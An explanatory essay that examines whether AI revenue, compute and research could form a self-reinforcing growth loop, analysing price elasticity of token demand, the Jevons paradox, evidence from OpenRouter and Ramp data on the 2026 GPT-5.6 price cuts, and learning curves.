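# Can AI-driven economic feedback loops produce rapid growth, and what could break them?

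## What is the loop, and what would count as rapid growth?

An AI-driven economic feedback loop is a cycle in which revenue from artificial intelligence (AI) pays for the computers and research that make the next generation of AI cheaper and more capable. The improved AI then takes on more work, which brings in more revenue. Some economists and AI researchers think this cycle could raise world economic growth from about 3 percent a year to 30 percent or more. Official forecasters expect AI to add a few tenths of a percentage point to annual growth.

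The disagreement is mostly about the size of the effects. AI companies have customers and spend money on computers and research, but it is much less clear how strongly each step affects the next, and whether something else runs out first.

Much of the argument concerns AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps, using tools, with little human input. While a chatbot can explain a fault in a computer program, an agent can also open the files, change the code, run the tests and try again when they fail. Agents read and write a great deal of text as they work, and AI companies usually charge for it by the token, a small unit of text that is often part of a word. Inside OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, agents working through its coding tool Codex produced 99.8 percent of the tokens that models wrote each week in mid-2026, according to *Building abundant intelligence*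 (2026), an essay by its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar.

All of this runs on compute, meaning computing power and the chips that supply it. Companies use it for training, which builds a model, and for inference, which runs the finished model to do work. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026), a paper on trading AI use as a commodity, treats training as a one-time fixed cost and inference as a cost that recurs with every use. A company that doubles its customers therefore needs roughly twice the inference but no second training run.

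### The loop, link by link

In July 2026 OpenAI cut the price of its GPT-5.6 Luna model by 80 percent, to $0.20 per million tokens read and $1.20 per million tokens written. Lower prices lead people to use a model more. Suppose checking a long contract takes a million tokens of reading and 100,000 of writing. The job cost $1.60 before the cut and costs 32 cents after it, so a firm that used to check only its largest contracts might now check all of them.

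How much more depends on what else the job costs. OpenAI points out that customers want a finished result, and that its full cost includes retries, errors and human oversight. If a lawyer spends ten minutes checking the agent's work, the fall from $1.60 to 32 cents barely changes the total cost.

Increased use must then raise revenue. After an 80 percent price cut, customers must buy five times as many tokens just to keep that model's revenue the same.

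For the loop to continue, AI companies have to turn revenue into compute and research. Friar (2026), in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, reports that OpenAI's compute grew from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to about 1.9 in 2025 (the industry measures data centers by the electricity they draw), while annual recurring revenue grew from $2 billion to more than $20 billion. She reads this as compute driving revenue, and believes that more compute would have brought in customers faster. She may be right, but the two figures would also rise together if demand came first and the company bought compute to meet it. Revenue also did not cover the spending. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), a paper on AI that helps to improve AI, notes that AI companies finance their spending largely from outside investment. For now, the step from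 revenue to compute and research depends on investors' expectations of later revenue.

Compute and research must in turn produce cheaper or better AI, and AI has begun to contribute directly to this step. OpenAI says its GPT-5.6 Sol model helped optimize the software that delivers its models to customers, cutting serving costs by 20 percent. The model also helped improve speculative decoding, a technique in which a quick draft of the next few tokens saves the main model work, raising the efficiency of token generation by more than 15 percent.

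When the cost per task falls, the same chips can run more agents, and better agents can do jobs that earlier ones could not. This lowers prices and increases use again. Some of the extra agents work on AI research, which creates a shorter loop that doesn't involve customers.

OpenAI has an interest in promoting this account because it sells the product and raises money on the prospect. Its figures are good evidence that every link in the loop exists at one company, but weak evidence of how much each link contributes.

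### Why more demand does not simply mean lower prices

A central difficulty for this account is that rising demand normally raises prices. If thousands of companies all want more agents this year, they bid against one another for the same chips, inference gets more expensive, and some of the new uses stop being worth the money. This is a balancing feedback loop, in which an increase in demand leads to a later decrease. In January 2026, Friar called compute the scarcest resource in AI, which suggests that the balancing loop is more than a theoretical possibility.

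So the loop reinforces itself only if growth in supply lowers costs faster than bidding raises them. Growth could lower costs in several ways. The fixed cost of training is spread over more customers, and chipmakers may learn to produce more cheaply as they produce more. Revenue also pays for research into efficiency. *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* (Friar, 2026) describes software that gets more work out of each chip, and chips that OpenAI designs for its own models.

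These forces take time, whereas the bidding starts at once, so AI could get more expensive for a year or two even if it gets far cheaper over the decade. A price cut by one seller doesn't prove that its costs have fallen, because it may be accepting a thinner margin to win customers from a rival.

### Elasticity and loop strength

An elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1 percent and everything else stays fixed. If the pace of AI progress has an elasticity of 1 with respect to compute, doubling compute doubles the pace. With an elasticity of 0.5, doubling compute raises the pace by only 41 percent.

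The strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities along it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1 percent more capable AI brings in 0.8 percent more revenue, 1 percent more revenue buys 1 percent more compute for research, and 1 percent more compute raises the pace of improvement by 0.5 percent. The loop strength is then 0.8 × 1 × 0.5, or 0.4. Because the elasticities multiply, one link near zero can bring the whole loop near zero, even if the others are strong.

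The strengths of loops acting on the same quantity add up. If agents' own work on AI research forms a second loop with a strength of 0.3, the total is 0.7. Past discoveries usually create another loop, since each discovery can make the next one easier or harder to find.

Cunningham and colleagues show that the dividing line is a total of one. A single equation is enough to see why. Let X be a quantity that feeds on itself, such as the capability of AI, and let it grow at the speed

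dX/dt = X^g

where g is the total loop strength. Dividing by X gives the growth rate, X^(g − 1). If g is below one, the growth rate falls as X gets larger. If g is exactly one, the growth rate never changes, which is ordinary exponential growth. If g is above one, the growth rate rises as X rises.

Starting from X = 1, the solution is X = [1 + (1 − g)t]^(1/(1 − g)), or e^t when g is exactly one. For three values of g it gives:

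| Periods elapsed | g = 0.5 | g = 1 | g = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 4 | 7.4 | 13 |
| 3 | 6.3 | 20 | 98 |
| 4 | 9 | 55 | 3,125 |
| 5 | 12 | 148 | no limit |

In the last column, the expression in square brackets shrinks to zero at period five, and X grows past every limit. No real quantity can do that, so the equation must leave out something that limits X before period five.

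After one period the three cases stand at 2.3, 2.7 and 3.1, a gap that noisy measurements could easily hide. So people can look at the same few years of AI progress and reasonably form opposite expectations.

When g is above one, the loop produces self-sustaining acceleration, meaning the growth rate keeps rising with no increase in outside inputs. AI has improved quickly, but its outside inputs also grew every year as companies hired more researchers and investors supplied more money, so we cannot tell from this progress what the loop could do by itself.

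### A real loop can still fade

*Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) gives a simple numerical example. A system with 200 units of input produces 20 units of output and reinvests a tenth of them, so its inputs grow by 2 units, or 1 percent. Once inputs have doubled to 400, the growth rate depends on how much output has risen. If output has also doubled, to 40, the system reinvests 4 units and still grows by 1 percent. If output has risen only to 30, it reinvests 3 units and growth slows to 0.75 percent. If output has risen to 50, it reinvests 5 units and growth rises to 1.25 percent. Output feeds back into input in all three cases, but growth speeds up only when output more than doubles.

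Most technologies never set off a self-sustaining cycle of growth. Todd's *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* gives the example of electric lighting, which changed daily life, but people stopped buying more lights once they had enough. Todd thinks AI that can do whole jobs would be different, but he describes a similar limit for AI without robots. Once everyone has plenty of expert advice, one more chip brings in less revenue than it costs to make.

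A loop that accelerates will not do so forever, because its strength can change. For much of history, each doubling of the human population came sooner than the last. By Davidson and colleagues' figures, the doubling from 200 million took 1,100 years and the one from 3.2 billion took 40, and then the pattern broke. They conclude that accelerating growth is always one part of an S-curve, which steepens and later flattens. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts" in AI for much the same reason. For instance, if the low-level programs that run on AI chips already reach 50 percent efficiency, further work can at most double it.

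An economy contains many such loops at once. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) finds that growth becomes explosive if the loops together overcome diminishing returns to research, which means that each further improvement tends to need more effort than the last.

### Three outcomes that people confuse

A fast-growing AI industry is the easiest outcome to observe. Fortune (2026) put the annualized revenue of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, at $47 billion in May 2026. Although that is remarkable for a company founded in 2021, it is less than 0.05 percent of annual world output, which exceeds $100 trillion, and part of it may be money that customers would otherwise have spent on something else. Cunningham and colleagues point out that their model applies to a single firm as well as to a country. They note that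 a firm's revenue can pay for chips and data that improve its AI, and that this loop can speed up AI progress without much effect on gross domestic product (GDP).

AI could also cause a one-time rise in the level of output. Suppose it lets an economy produce 50 percent more than it otherwise would, and businesses take ten years to adopt it fully. If the economy previously grew by 2 percent a year, it would grow by about 6 percent a year during that decade, then return to 2 percent. The gain in income would be large and permanent, but a forecast that assumed the decade's faster growth would continue would be much too high.

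For the growth rate to stay higher, something must keep growing faster after everyone has adopted the technology. The economists Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production, so that machines can build more machines, would raise the growth rate dramatically, but automating research alone might not.

### How fast is explosive?

*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) provides the usual benchmark. It defines growth as explosive when the world's yearly output, adjusted for inflation, exceeds 130 percent of its highest level in any earlier year. Comparing output with its earlier peak excludes growth that is only a recovery from a crash.

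Rich countries grow far more slowly than this. The Korea Times' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026) reports that advanced economies grew by 2.0 percent in 2025 and that the International Monetary Fund expects 2.1 percent in 2026. The Business Times' *OECD lifts global growth forecasts as economy weathers energy shock* reports that the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, expects 2026 growth of 2.5 percent in the United States, 1 percent in the euro zone and 3.2 percent worldwide. Thirty percent is about ten times the world's present rate and fifteen times that of rich countries. An economy growing at 2 percent a year doubles in 35 years, while one growing at 30 percent doubles in under three and is almost fourteen times its starting size after ten.

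The OECD estimates that AI could add 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points a year to productivity growth, according to Xinhua's *Global economic growth projected at 3.2 pct in 2026* (2026). The top of that range would raise growth from 2 percent to 2.6 percent and shorten the doubling time from 35 years to 27. But the estimate starts from current adoption, with fewer than 10 percent of people using AI every day at work, so it has little bearing on what would happen if agents could do most jobs.

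The 30 percent line measures only the speed of growth. A one-time gain can cross it if it comes quickly enough. For example, an economy that doubles its output in two years and then slows down has grown by 41 percent a year during those two years. Steady growth of 30 percent a year also qualifies, although it is not accelerating. Some authors reserve words such as "singularity" for the much stronger claim of growth without limit in finite time, as in the last column of the table.

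Growth can accelerate very slowly. If the whole economy followed the one-variable rule with a loop strength of 1.2 and started at 2 percent growth, it would take about 233 years to reach 30 percent. Explosive growth within a few decades therefore requires a loop strength well above one or a fast starting growth rate.

To get from a price cut to growth on that scale, the loop would have to hold at each of these points:

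1. Buyers spend more on AI in total when its price falls.
2. Growing demand makes AI cheaper over time, and goes on doing so for longer than in earlier industries that expanded this way.
3. Someone buys what the agents produce, for consumption, investment, government use or export.
4. Agents replace human labor widely enough for a workforce that companies can copy to speed up the whole economy.
5. The loops are strong enough together to outweigh diminishing returns.
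6. Chips, memory and electricity keep pace, and so does the supply of data.
7. The tasks that AI cannot do don't hold back all the rest.
8. Investors go on paying until revenue can take over.
9. Governments and the public let it happen.

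## When AI gets cheaper, do buyers spend more on it?

Whether a price cut like OpenAI's 80 percent cut for Luna raises or lowers revenue depends on the price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage by which the amount bought rises when the price falls by 1 percent and nothing else changes. (Economists usually give it a minus sign, because price and quantity move in opposite directions. It is simpler here to leave the sign out.)

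A common way to write demand is

Q = A × p^(−ε)

where Q is the number of tokens bought, p is the price, ε is the elasticity, and A stands for everything else that affects demand, such as how good the models are and how many firms have learned to use them. Total spending is price times quantity, or A × p^(1 − ε). If ε is above one, a lower price raises total spending. If ε is below one, a lower price reduces spending even though people use more. For an 80 percent price cut, the formula gives:

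| Elasticity | Tokens bought | Total spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.2 times | 0.45 times |
| 1 | 5 times | unchanged |
| 1.1 | 5.9 times | 1.2 times |
| 1.5 | 11.2 times | 2.2 times |

The feedback loop needs more than an elasticity slightly above one. When the price falls by 1 percent, revenue rises by about ε − 1 percent, where ε is the elasticity. An elasticity of 1.1 therefore gives the link from price to revenue a strength of only 0.1, and a loop that ran only through price would be very weak.

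### What the Jevons paradox requires

People who expect cheaper AI to raise spending on it often cite the Jevons paradox. In 1865, the English economist William Stanley Jevons observed that coal consumption soared after steam engines began to use less coal for each task (Rogelberg, 2026, *Tokens are getting cheaper, but companies are spending even more on AI*).

Compute is AI's equivalent of coal. Suppose new software halves the compute needed for each token, and the price of a token halves too. If customers buy 50 percent more tokens, compute use falls by a quarter, and if they buy three times as many, it rises by half. Compute use rises only if the number of tokens more than doubles, which requires an elasticity above one. This condition is harder to meet when sellers keep part of the saving. If the cost halves but the price falls by only 30 percent, the number of tokens must still more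 than double for compute use to rise, which requires an elasticity above about 1.9.

A rise in use is therefore not enough to show the paradox, since people buy more of almost anything when it gets cheaper. Even specialists often make the mistake of treating it as enough. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analyzes more than 100 trillion tokens of traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can reach hundreds of models through one connection. It reports that cheap, fast models led people to use more tokens in total, and treats this as some evidence of the paradox. But without knowing how far the price fell, we can't tell whether spending or compute use also rose.

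For large price changes, elasticity is the logarithm of the quantity ratio divided by the logarithm of the price ratio. If the price falls by 80 percent and use doubles, spending falls by 60 percent and the elasticity is 0.43 in absolute value. Dividing the percentage changes, 100 by 80, gives 1.25, which wrongly implies that spending rose.

### Comparing the same model across sellers

Comparing cheap models with expensive ones is a weak way to measure the elasticity, because differences in quality hide the effect of price. Aubakirova and colleagues plotted price against use for the models on OpenRouter and found an almost flat trend line, with a 10 percent lower price going with only 0.5 to 0.7 percent more use. They describe demand as inelastic, but they also say that they did not try to analyze cause and effect. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost users about 13 times as much per token as Google's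 Gemini 2.0 Flash and still handled more tokens, presumably because many users thought it was better.

Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) avoided much of this problem in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*. They used data from OpenRouter and Microsoft's Azure cloud service, and their elasticities come from the OpenRouter data. Anyone with enough chips can download an open-source model and sell access to it, so several companies often sell the same model at different prices. They compared those sellers day by day. Because the model is identical, its quality can't explain why one seller gets more traffic than another.

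They ran three versions of the calculation on 32,539 daily observations. The simplest compares all models on the same date and gives an elasticity of 0.55 (standard error 0.09). Adding a control for each model raises the estimate to 1.08 (standard error 0.19), which shows how much differences in quality between models had lowered the first estimate. Their preferred version compares sellers of the same model on the same day and allows for lasting differences between sellers, such as reliability. It gives 1.11 (standard error 0.22).

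That is slightly above the dividing line of one, but the 95 percent range runs from about 0.7 to 1.5, so the true value could be on either side. More importantly, 1.11 is the elasticity for a single seller. When a seller cuts its price, some of its new traffic comes from other companies selling the same model and adds nothing to the total. The elasticity for the whole market must be smaller, which is why Demirer and colleagues see limited scope for the Jevons paradox in the short run. OpenRouter's software also inflates the estimate, because users can let it choose a seller for them and it takes price into account. Part of the measured response therefore comes from the software, not from buyers.

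The figure could be higher over a longer period. An elasticity of 1.11 is surprisingly low for companies selling an identical model, and probably means that many developers don't check prices every day. A method based on daily price differences will miss a firm that takes six months to decide that AI is now cheap enough for its customer service. Demirer and colleagues accept this, and say the paradox could still hold in the long run. Their sample is also unusual because it covers only open-source models, on a platform that mostly serves app developers and startups, where programming accounts for nearly half of recent use.

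When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of its predecessor fell by almost as much as use of the new model rose. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a cheap and fast model that was not among the most capable, came out the same month, and total traffic grew roughly in line with its use. This suggests that cheap models can bring in new work, although comparing the 20 days before and after a release can't rule out other causes.

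The short-run elasticity for the market as a whole is therefore probably below one. Nobody has measured the long-run elasticity well.

### The GPT-5.6 discounts

In the summer of 2026, buyers on OpenRouter saw much larger price changes than those Demirer and colleagues studied. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) describes Luna as the fastest and cheapest version of GPT-5.6, Terra as mid-range and Sol as the most powerful, and mentions pressure on OpenAI from cheaper Chinese models. From July 27 to August 14, Luna and Terra were half price on OpenRouter. On July 30, OpenAI also cut its list prices by 80 percent for Luna and 20 percent for Terra. Together, the two reductions made Luna 90 percent and Terra 60 percent cheaper than before, while Sol stayed at full price.

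OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* compares average daily use during the discount with average daily use from July 8 to July 26. The post gives the token figures in the table below. The spending and elasticity columns are calculated from those figures.

| Model | Price, compared with before | Tokens | Spending | Implied elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | 0.1 times | 13.8 times | about 1.4 times | about 1.1 |
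| Terra | 0.4 times | 5.6 times | about 2.2 times | about 1.9 |
| Sol | unchanged | 1.1 times | about 1.1 times | none |

These calculations are approximate because the discount was only 50 percent for the first three of the 19 days. If customers had used Luna equally every day, spending on it would have been nearly 2.3 times the earlier level. They probably used it less on those three days, when it cost more, so the true figure should be between 1.4 and 2.3. The same correction hardly changes Terra's figure.

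So buyers spent more on both models after the price fell. That does not show that they spent more on AI as a whole, which would support the first link in the loop. The price cut covered only two models among hundreds, and customers could switch to them from models whose prices had not changed. A developer who moves work from a rival model at $1 per million tokens to Luna at 10 cents spends more on Luna but cuts total spending on that work by 90 percent.

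There are signs that this happened on a large scale. Luna and Terra's combined share of all tokens on OpenRouter rose from 0.7 to 7.8 percent. Other companies' models lost 5.3 percentage points and OpenAI's other models lost 1.9, so about three quarters of the gain came from competitors. OpenRouter reads this as competitive displacement, which is partly right, but shares have to add up to 100 percent, so rivals would have lost some share even if their customers had bought as much as before. OpenRouter also says that use of other companies' models generally rose a little, although Anthropic's fell. These figures can't separate new use from tokens that would otherwise have gone to another model.

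Usage after OpenRouter's half-price offer ended makes the elasticities look even less reliable. The price of both models doubled, yet their combined daily use rose to 1.38 times its average during the discount. Only about 32 percent of the customers who had tried them during the discount were still using them. OpenRouter (2026) attributed the higher volume mostly to a few very large users. The data after the discount cover only six days, but they show that a few customers adopting a new model can increase its total use even when its price doubles. All three models had launched on July 9, so the same kind of adoption probably also explains some of the growth during the discount.

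### Redesigning software around cheap tokens

The best argument for a high long-run elasticity is that firms will eventually build different software. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, set this out in a mathematical model. Each firm in it sells a service and chooses how elaborate to make the agent behind it, for instance how many reasoning steps it takes or how much text it keeps in memory. A more elaborate agent produces better work but uses more tokens for each unit of service. The firm's total use is then

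tokens = units of service × tokens per unit

and a fall in price can raise both terms. Zhang and Zhang call the first response the scale effect and the second the architectural intensity effect. The elasticity of demand is the sum of the two, so it can exceed one when neither does. With invented numbers, a scale effect of 0.6 and an architectural effect of 0.7 would give 1.3.

After the price cut, the firm that uses an agent to check contracts pays 32 cents per contract instead of $1.60. It could have the agent read each contract five times, with different instructions each time, and compare the answers, which would bring the bill back to $1.60 per contract. The firm would then be using five times as many tokens to check the same number of contracts. If the better results led it to check more contracts, its total spending would rise above what it was before the price cut. A study of daily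 price changes would capture almost none of this, because firms take months to redesign software.

Cheaper AI could plausibly lead buyers to spend more on it, but the size of the effect is unknown. Zhang and Zhang report an elasticity of 1.42, at which halving the price would raise spending by about a third. The figure comes from a simulation of 50 imaginary firms, which responded to a 50 percent price cut by increasing their agents' reasoning depth by 45 percent and their memory by 38 percent. Zhang and Zhang present this as empirical confirmation of the paradox, but the result depends on parameters they chose, including how fast token use grows as an agent becomes more elaborate. In their own theory, spending rises only if firms respond strongly enough to lower prices, and the simulation can't show whether real firms do.

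Demand may respond less strongly to lower prices. Zhang and Zhang assume that each addition to an agent helps less than the one before, and a fifth reading of a contract probably finds few errors that the first four missed. Firms also set budgets. Rogelberg reports that Uber used up its AI budget in the first four months of 2026 and later capped spending at $1,500 a month per employee. A firm that always spends up to a fixed limit has an elasticity of one, because when the price halves, it buys twice as many tokens for the same total.

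Firms also seem to be at an early stage of the change. In November 2026 Ramp, which manages business spending and publishes research based on its customers' payments, found that people still direct and supervise most of the AI use that businesses pay for. We can therefore learn little from current spending about what happens once software runs agents by itself. The finding doesn't refute the argument, though, since an agent that an employee starts and checks can still use a great many tokens.

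### Why rising spending doesn't settle it

Spending on AI has grown greatly while the price of a given quality of AI has fallen, and many commentators treat this as proof that demand is elastic. Rogelberg reports that spending on language models had doubled since late 2025, according to the Silicon Data Token Expenditure Index. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, called the increase "Jevons paradox in action."

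Despite its name, the index measures the price per million tokens, according to Chase's *Top Market Takeaways* (2026), which says it had risen by more than 60 percent between December 2025 and mid-July. The index averages over the models people actually use, so it rises when customers move to more expensive models, even if no seller has raised a price. A doubling means buyers were paying twice as much per token. They may well have been spending more in total too, but the index doesn't measure total spending. It has also fallen since May. Okoone's *AI token spending has fallen 20% from its may peak* puts it a fifth below that month's high, though still above its December level.

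Ramp's figures do cover total spending. In its spring report, Ramp (2026) found that average monthly spending on tokens had grown 13-fold since January 2025. Ramp (2026) reported in April that total monthly AI spending had quadrupled in the year to February. These increases aren't enough to estimate an elasticity, because models got much better over the same months and many more firms started using them.

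In the formula at the start of this section, A rose while p fell, and both changes increase the number of tokens sold. Rogelberg cites an estimate by the consulting firm Bain that the cost of tokens halved during 2025 while consumption grew by 450 percent, to 5.5 times its earlier level. If the price cut explains all of that growth, the elasticity is about 2.5. But if better models and new customers would have tripled consumption at an unchanged price, the price cut explains only the remaining factor of 1.8, and the elasticity is about 0.9. The elasticity could therefore be well above one or slightly below it, depending on how much consumption would have grown without the price cut, which nobody has measured. Bain's analysts attribute part of the growth to companies upgrading to newer models.

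More recent data, which are just as hard to interpret, show spending falling along with prices. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) reports that the average price its customers paid per million tokens fell by 41 percent, from $1.15 in March to 68 cents in September. In August, monthly AI spending per employee at the top 1 percent of firms fell by 9.7 percent, to $7,205. Those firms account for about 80 percent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue from businesses, according to Fortune (2026). Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, warns that use may not grow enough to make up for lower prices, which would be a problem for investors.

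But one month is weak evidence. Kharazian points out that many engineers take August off and that the top 1 percent is a small, volatile group. Ramp had also just revised its July figure for these firms from about $7,400 to about $8,000 after late transactions came in. A similar revision to the August figure would erase most of the fall.

The feedback loop can continue despite a low price elasticity if better models keep raising A, because revenue then grows even when price cuts add nothing to it. Better models seem to be the more likely explanation for the growth so far. If so, future revenue will depend on how much buyers want the most capable models and how many firms have yet to start paying for AI. Ramp found that the most advanced models' share of tokens fell from a peak of 53 percent in August to 45 percent in September, as some companies made cheaper models the default for their staff.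 By October, 56.8 percent of the American businesses in its data were paying for AI, so that share cannot double again.

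## Does more demand make AI cheaper?

AI has become much cheaper, but the feedback loop works only if demand caused some of the price drop. If prices would have fallen just as fast with half as many customers, then technical progress makes AI cheaper and people use more of it, but the extra use doesn't lower prices further.

### The price record

The price of a fixed level of AI ability has fallen sharply. Demirer and colleagues looked for the cheapest model at each level of a composite test score and found that the price per token of a model as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, fell about a thousandfold in two years.

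In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) measured the cost of whole tests and found a slower fall. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a set of science, mathematics or programming questions by the price per token. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the cost of reaching a given score fell five- to tenfold a year, compared with about 32-fold a year for a thousandfold fall over two years. Some of the gap probably comes from reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, so an answer can be expensive even when each token is cheap.

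The prices buyers paid did not collapse in this way. According to Demirer and colleagues, the average price on OpenRouter in 2025 stayed near $1 per million tokens read and moved between about $2 and $4 per million tokens written. Customers mostly got better models rather than lower prices. According to Gundlach and colleagues, the cost of running the newest leading models through the tests rose 3- to 18-fold a year because those models were larger and reasoned at greater length.

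Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, finds a similar split between cheap and expensive models. Token prices halved every 1.10 years for the cheapest models and every 1.55 years for mid-range ones, while flagship models showed no clear trend. These half-lives are rough, because they come from 62 prices and time explains only 19 percent of the price variation among cheap models and 31 percent among mid-range ones. Du also caps the middle tier at $5 per million tokens, but uses GPT-4, which cost $30 at launch, as an example of that tier.

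In 2026 the average price finally fell. Phillips (2026), in *The AI boom has a new complication*, reports that Silicon Data's index dropped 54 percent, from $2.07 per million tokens in late May to less than $1 in October. Ramp's index of what businesses pay OpenAI and Anthropic dropped 48 percent from its peak in late February. Sellers had cut prices and customers had moved to cheaper models, but agents also pulled the average down. An agent sends the same instructions and history back to the model at every step, and sellers charge much less for this repeated text because they can store the earlier computation and reuse it. The average price per token can therefore fall while the customer pays as much as before for a finished job. Cheaper hardware is unlikely to explain the drop, since chip rental prices rose in 2026.

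### What extra customers do to costs

A company that serves more customers learns how to serve them more cheaply, which economists call learning by doing. OpenAI, for example, studies its live traffic to find machines that sit idle while others are overloaded, and a service with few users would have little traffic to study.

More demand also spreads the fixed cost of training over more tokens. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train and 50 cents per million tokens to run. If it produces 1,000 trillion tokens before the company retires it, training adds $1 per million tokens, for a full cost of $1.50. With twice as many tokens the full cost is $1, and with ten times as many it is 60 cents. Each doubling saves less than the last, because the full cost can't fall below the 50 cents for running the model. The company will probably spend more on training its next model, which raises the average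 cost again.

Across 18 models, Du finds that a 1 percent higher training cost goes with a price only 0.43 percent higher, and concludes that sellers spread the cost over more users. But models that cost more to train are often larger and also cost more to run, which would produce the same pattern. The estimate also falls to 0.13 percent when the comparison accounts for differences between sellers, though only 12 models remain in that comparison.

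Gundlach and colleagues estimate that research, through better algorithms, has lowered AI prices more than hardware or competition has. They isolated its effect by looking at open-source models, because competition keeps their prices close to cost. After removing the effect of cheaper hardware, they found that prices still fell threefold each year. They attribute this to better algorithms, a broad category that includes better training data and model design. One example is the "mixture of experts" design, in which a model uses only some of its parts for each token. Du notes that DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) at a time.

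Jamasb (2007) compared electricity generating technologies at different stages of development and generally found that research lowered costs more than learning by doing did. The difference matters for the AI loop because learning by doing depends on how much a company sells, while research depends on how much money it has. Phillips reports that businesses in Ramp's data used more tokens in August and September 2026 but spent no more on them. AI companies could still learn from the extra use, but these customers gave them no more money for research.

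Even the research that makes AI cheaper is only partly a response to demand. Investors fund much of it, and a company can copy a published method without having any customers.

A growing market also attracts competitors. Demirer and colleagues counted 27 companies selling access to models on OpenRouter in November 2024 and 90 in December 2025. Du finds that the price trend changed in May 2024 and interprets this as the point when competition replaced technology as the driver of falling prices. But GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V2 both came out that month, and they were technical advances as well as cheap rivals, so the timing doesn't show whether competition or technology drove prices down.

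Competition has a limited effect on prices. If profit makes up half of the price, rivals can force the price down by half, but after that it can fall only as fast as costs do. Lower profits also leave the seller less money to spend on research.

### AI that lowers its own running cost

OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (July 2026) reports that the model Sol did much of the work of making itself cheaper to run. Earlier industries did not have this way of lowering costs.

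Sol looked for waste in the calculation that predicts the next token from text. It found steps that the system could do in advance, do in parallel or skip, and rewrote the kernels, the low-level programs that carry out the calculation on the chips. This kernel work produced the 20 percent saving in serving costs. For speculative decoding, Sol designed and ran hundreds of experiments on the small model that writes the drafts, supervised its training, and stepped in when hardware failed or the training became unstable. The better drafts account for the gain of more than 15 percent in token generation. Engineers also used Sol to choose settings for different workloads, because there were too many combinations to search systematically by hand.

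OpenAI announced the price cuts for Luna and Terra the day after this account appeared, but these savings are too small to explain Luna's 80 percent cut. If the two savings are separate and apply equally to every model, the cost of a token falls to 0.8 ÷ 1.15, or about 70 percent of its earlier level, while Luna's price fell to 20 percent. OpenAI says better load balancing also "dramatically" reduced costs, but gives no figure. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) attributes the new prices to years of improvements. But Luna was only three weeks old, so most of those improvements presumably existed when OpenAI set the original price.

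Competition probably explains much of the rest. Axios notes that price cuts often come months after a launch, and Demirer and colleagues found that the price of most closed models never changes after launch. The cut brought Luna's price just below that of Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which cost $1.50 per million output tokens. The software developer Willison (2026) switched his demonstration site from the Google model to Luna the same day. Roytburg (2026), in *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, reports that the average price businesses paid OpenAI fell by 38 percent between the start of August and early September, to 48 cents per million tokens. The average price they paid Anthropic fell by 22 percent, to 90 cents.

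The self-optimization is real, but it has had only a modest effect on the price so far. OpenAI says the work happened "within a human-led process", and it does not estimate how much its engineers would have saved without Sol. If a company passed the whole 30 percent saving on to customers, its revenue would rise by about 4 percent at an elasticity of 1.1. The savings matter more for the shorter loop inside an AI company, because serving customers with less compute leaves more for research.

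### Does experience cause costs to fall?

Economists often summarize the link from demand to cost with a learning curve, in which unit cost falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles. As a formula,

c = c₀ × Q^(−b)

where c is the unit cost, c₀ is the cost of the first unit and Q now stands for all output so far, instead of the amount bought in one period. The percentage saved with each doubling is the learning rate, equal to 1 − 2^(−b). A 20 percent learning rate means b is about 0.32. The pattern is also known as Wright's law, after Theodore Wright, who described it for aircraft in 1936.

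Under a generalized form of Moore's law, a rival to Wright's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage each year regardless of how much is produced. If this is right, extra demand does not lower costs. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested both rules on 62 technologies, from transistors to beer. They fitted each rule to the data up to a past date, then checked its forecasts against what happened later. Wright's law forecast best, but Moore's law was close behind.

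The two rules perform so similarly because output usually grows at a steady rate. If total output doubles every year and cost falls by 20 percent every year, the data fit a 20 percent learning rate and a 20 percent annual decline equally well. Uneven growth would help separate the two rules, but it rarely appears in the data. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) shows that adding up all past production to get total output smooths out most of the ups and downs.

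The cause can also run backward, since lower prices lead people to buy more. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, explain the problem with a model by the economist William Nordhaus. Let a be the rate at which outside progress lowers cost, d the rate at which demand would grow at an unchanged price, and ε the elasticity of demand. A researcher who plots cost against total output will then measure

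apparent b = (a + bd) / (aε + d)

which equals the true b only if a is zero. Suppose experience has no effect at all, so that b is zero, while outside progress lowers cost by 20 percent a year, demand grows by 30 percent a year and the elasticity is 1.1. The apparent b is 0.2 ÷ 0.52, or 0.38. The researcher would report a learning rate of 23 percent for an industry that learned nothing from experience.

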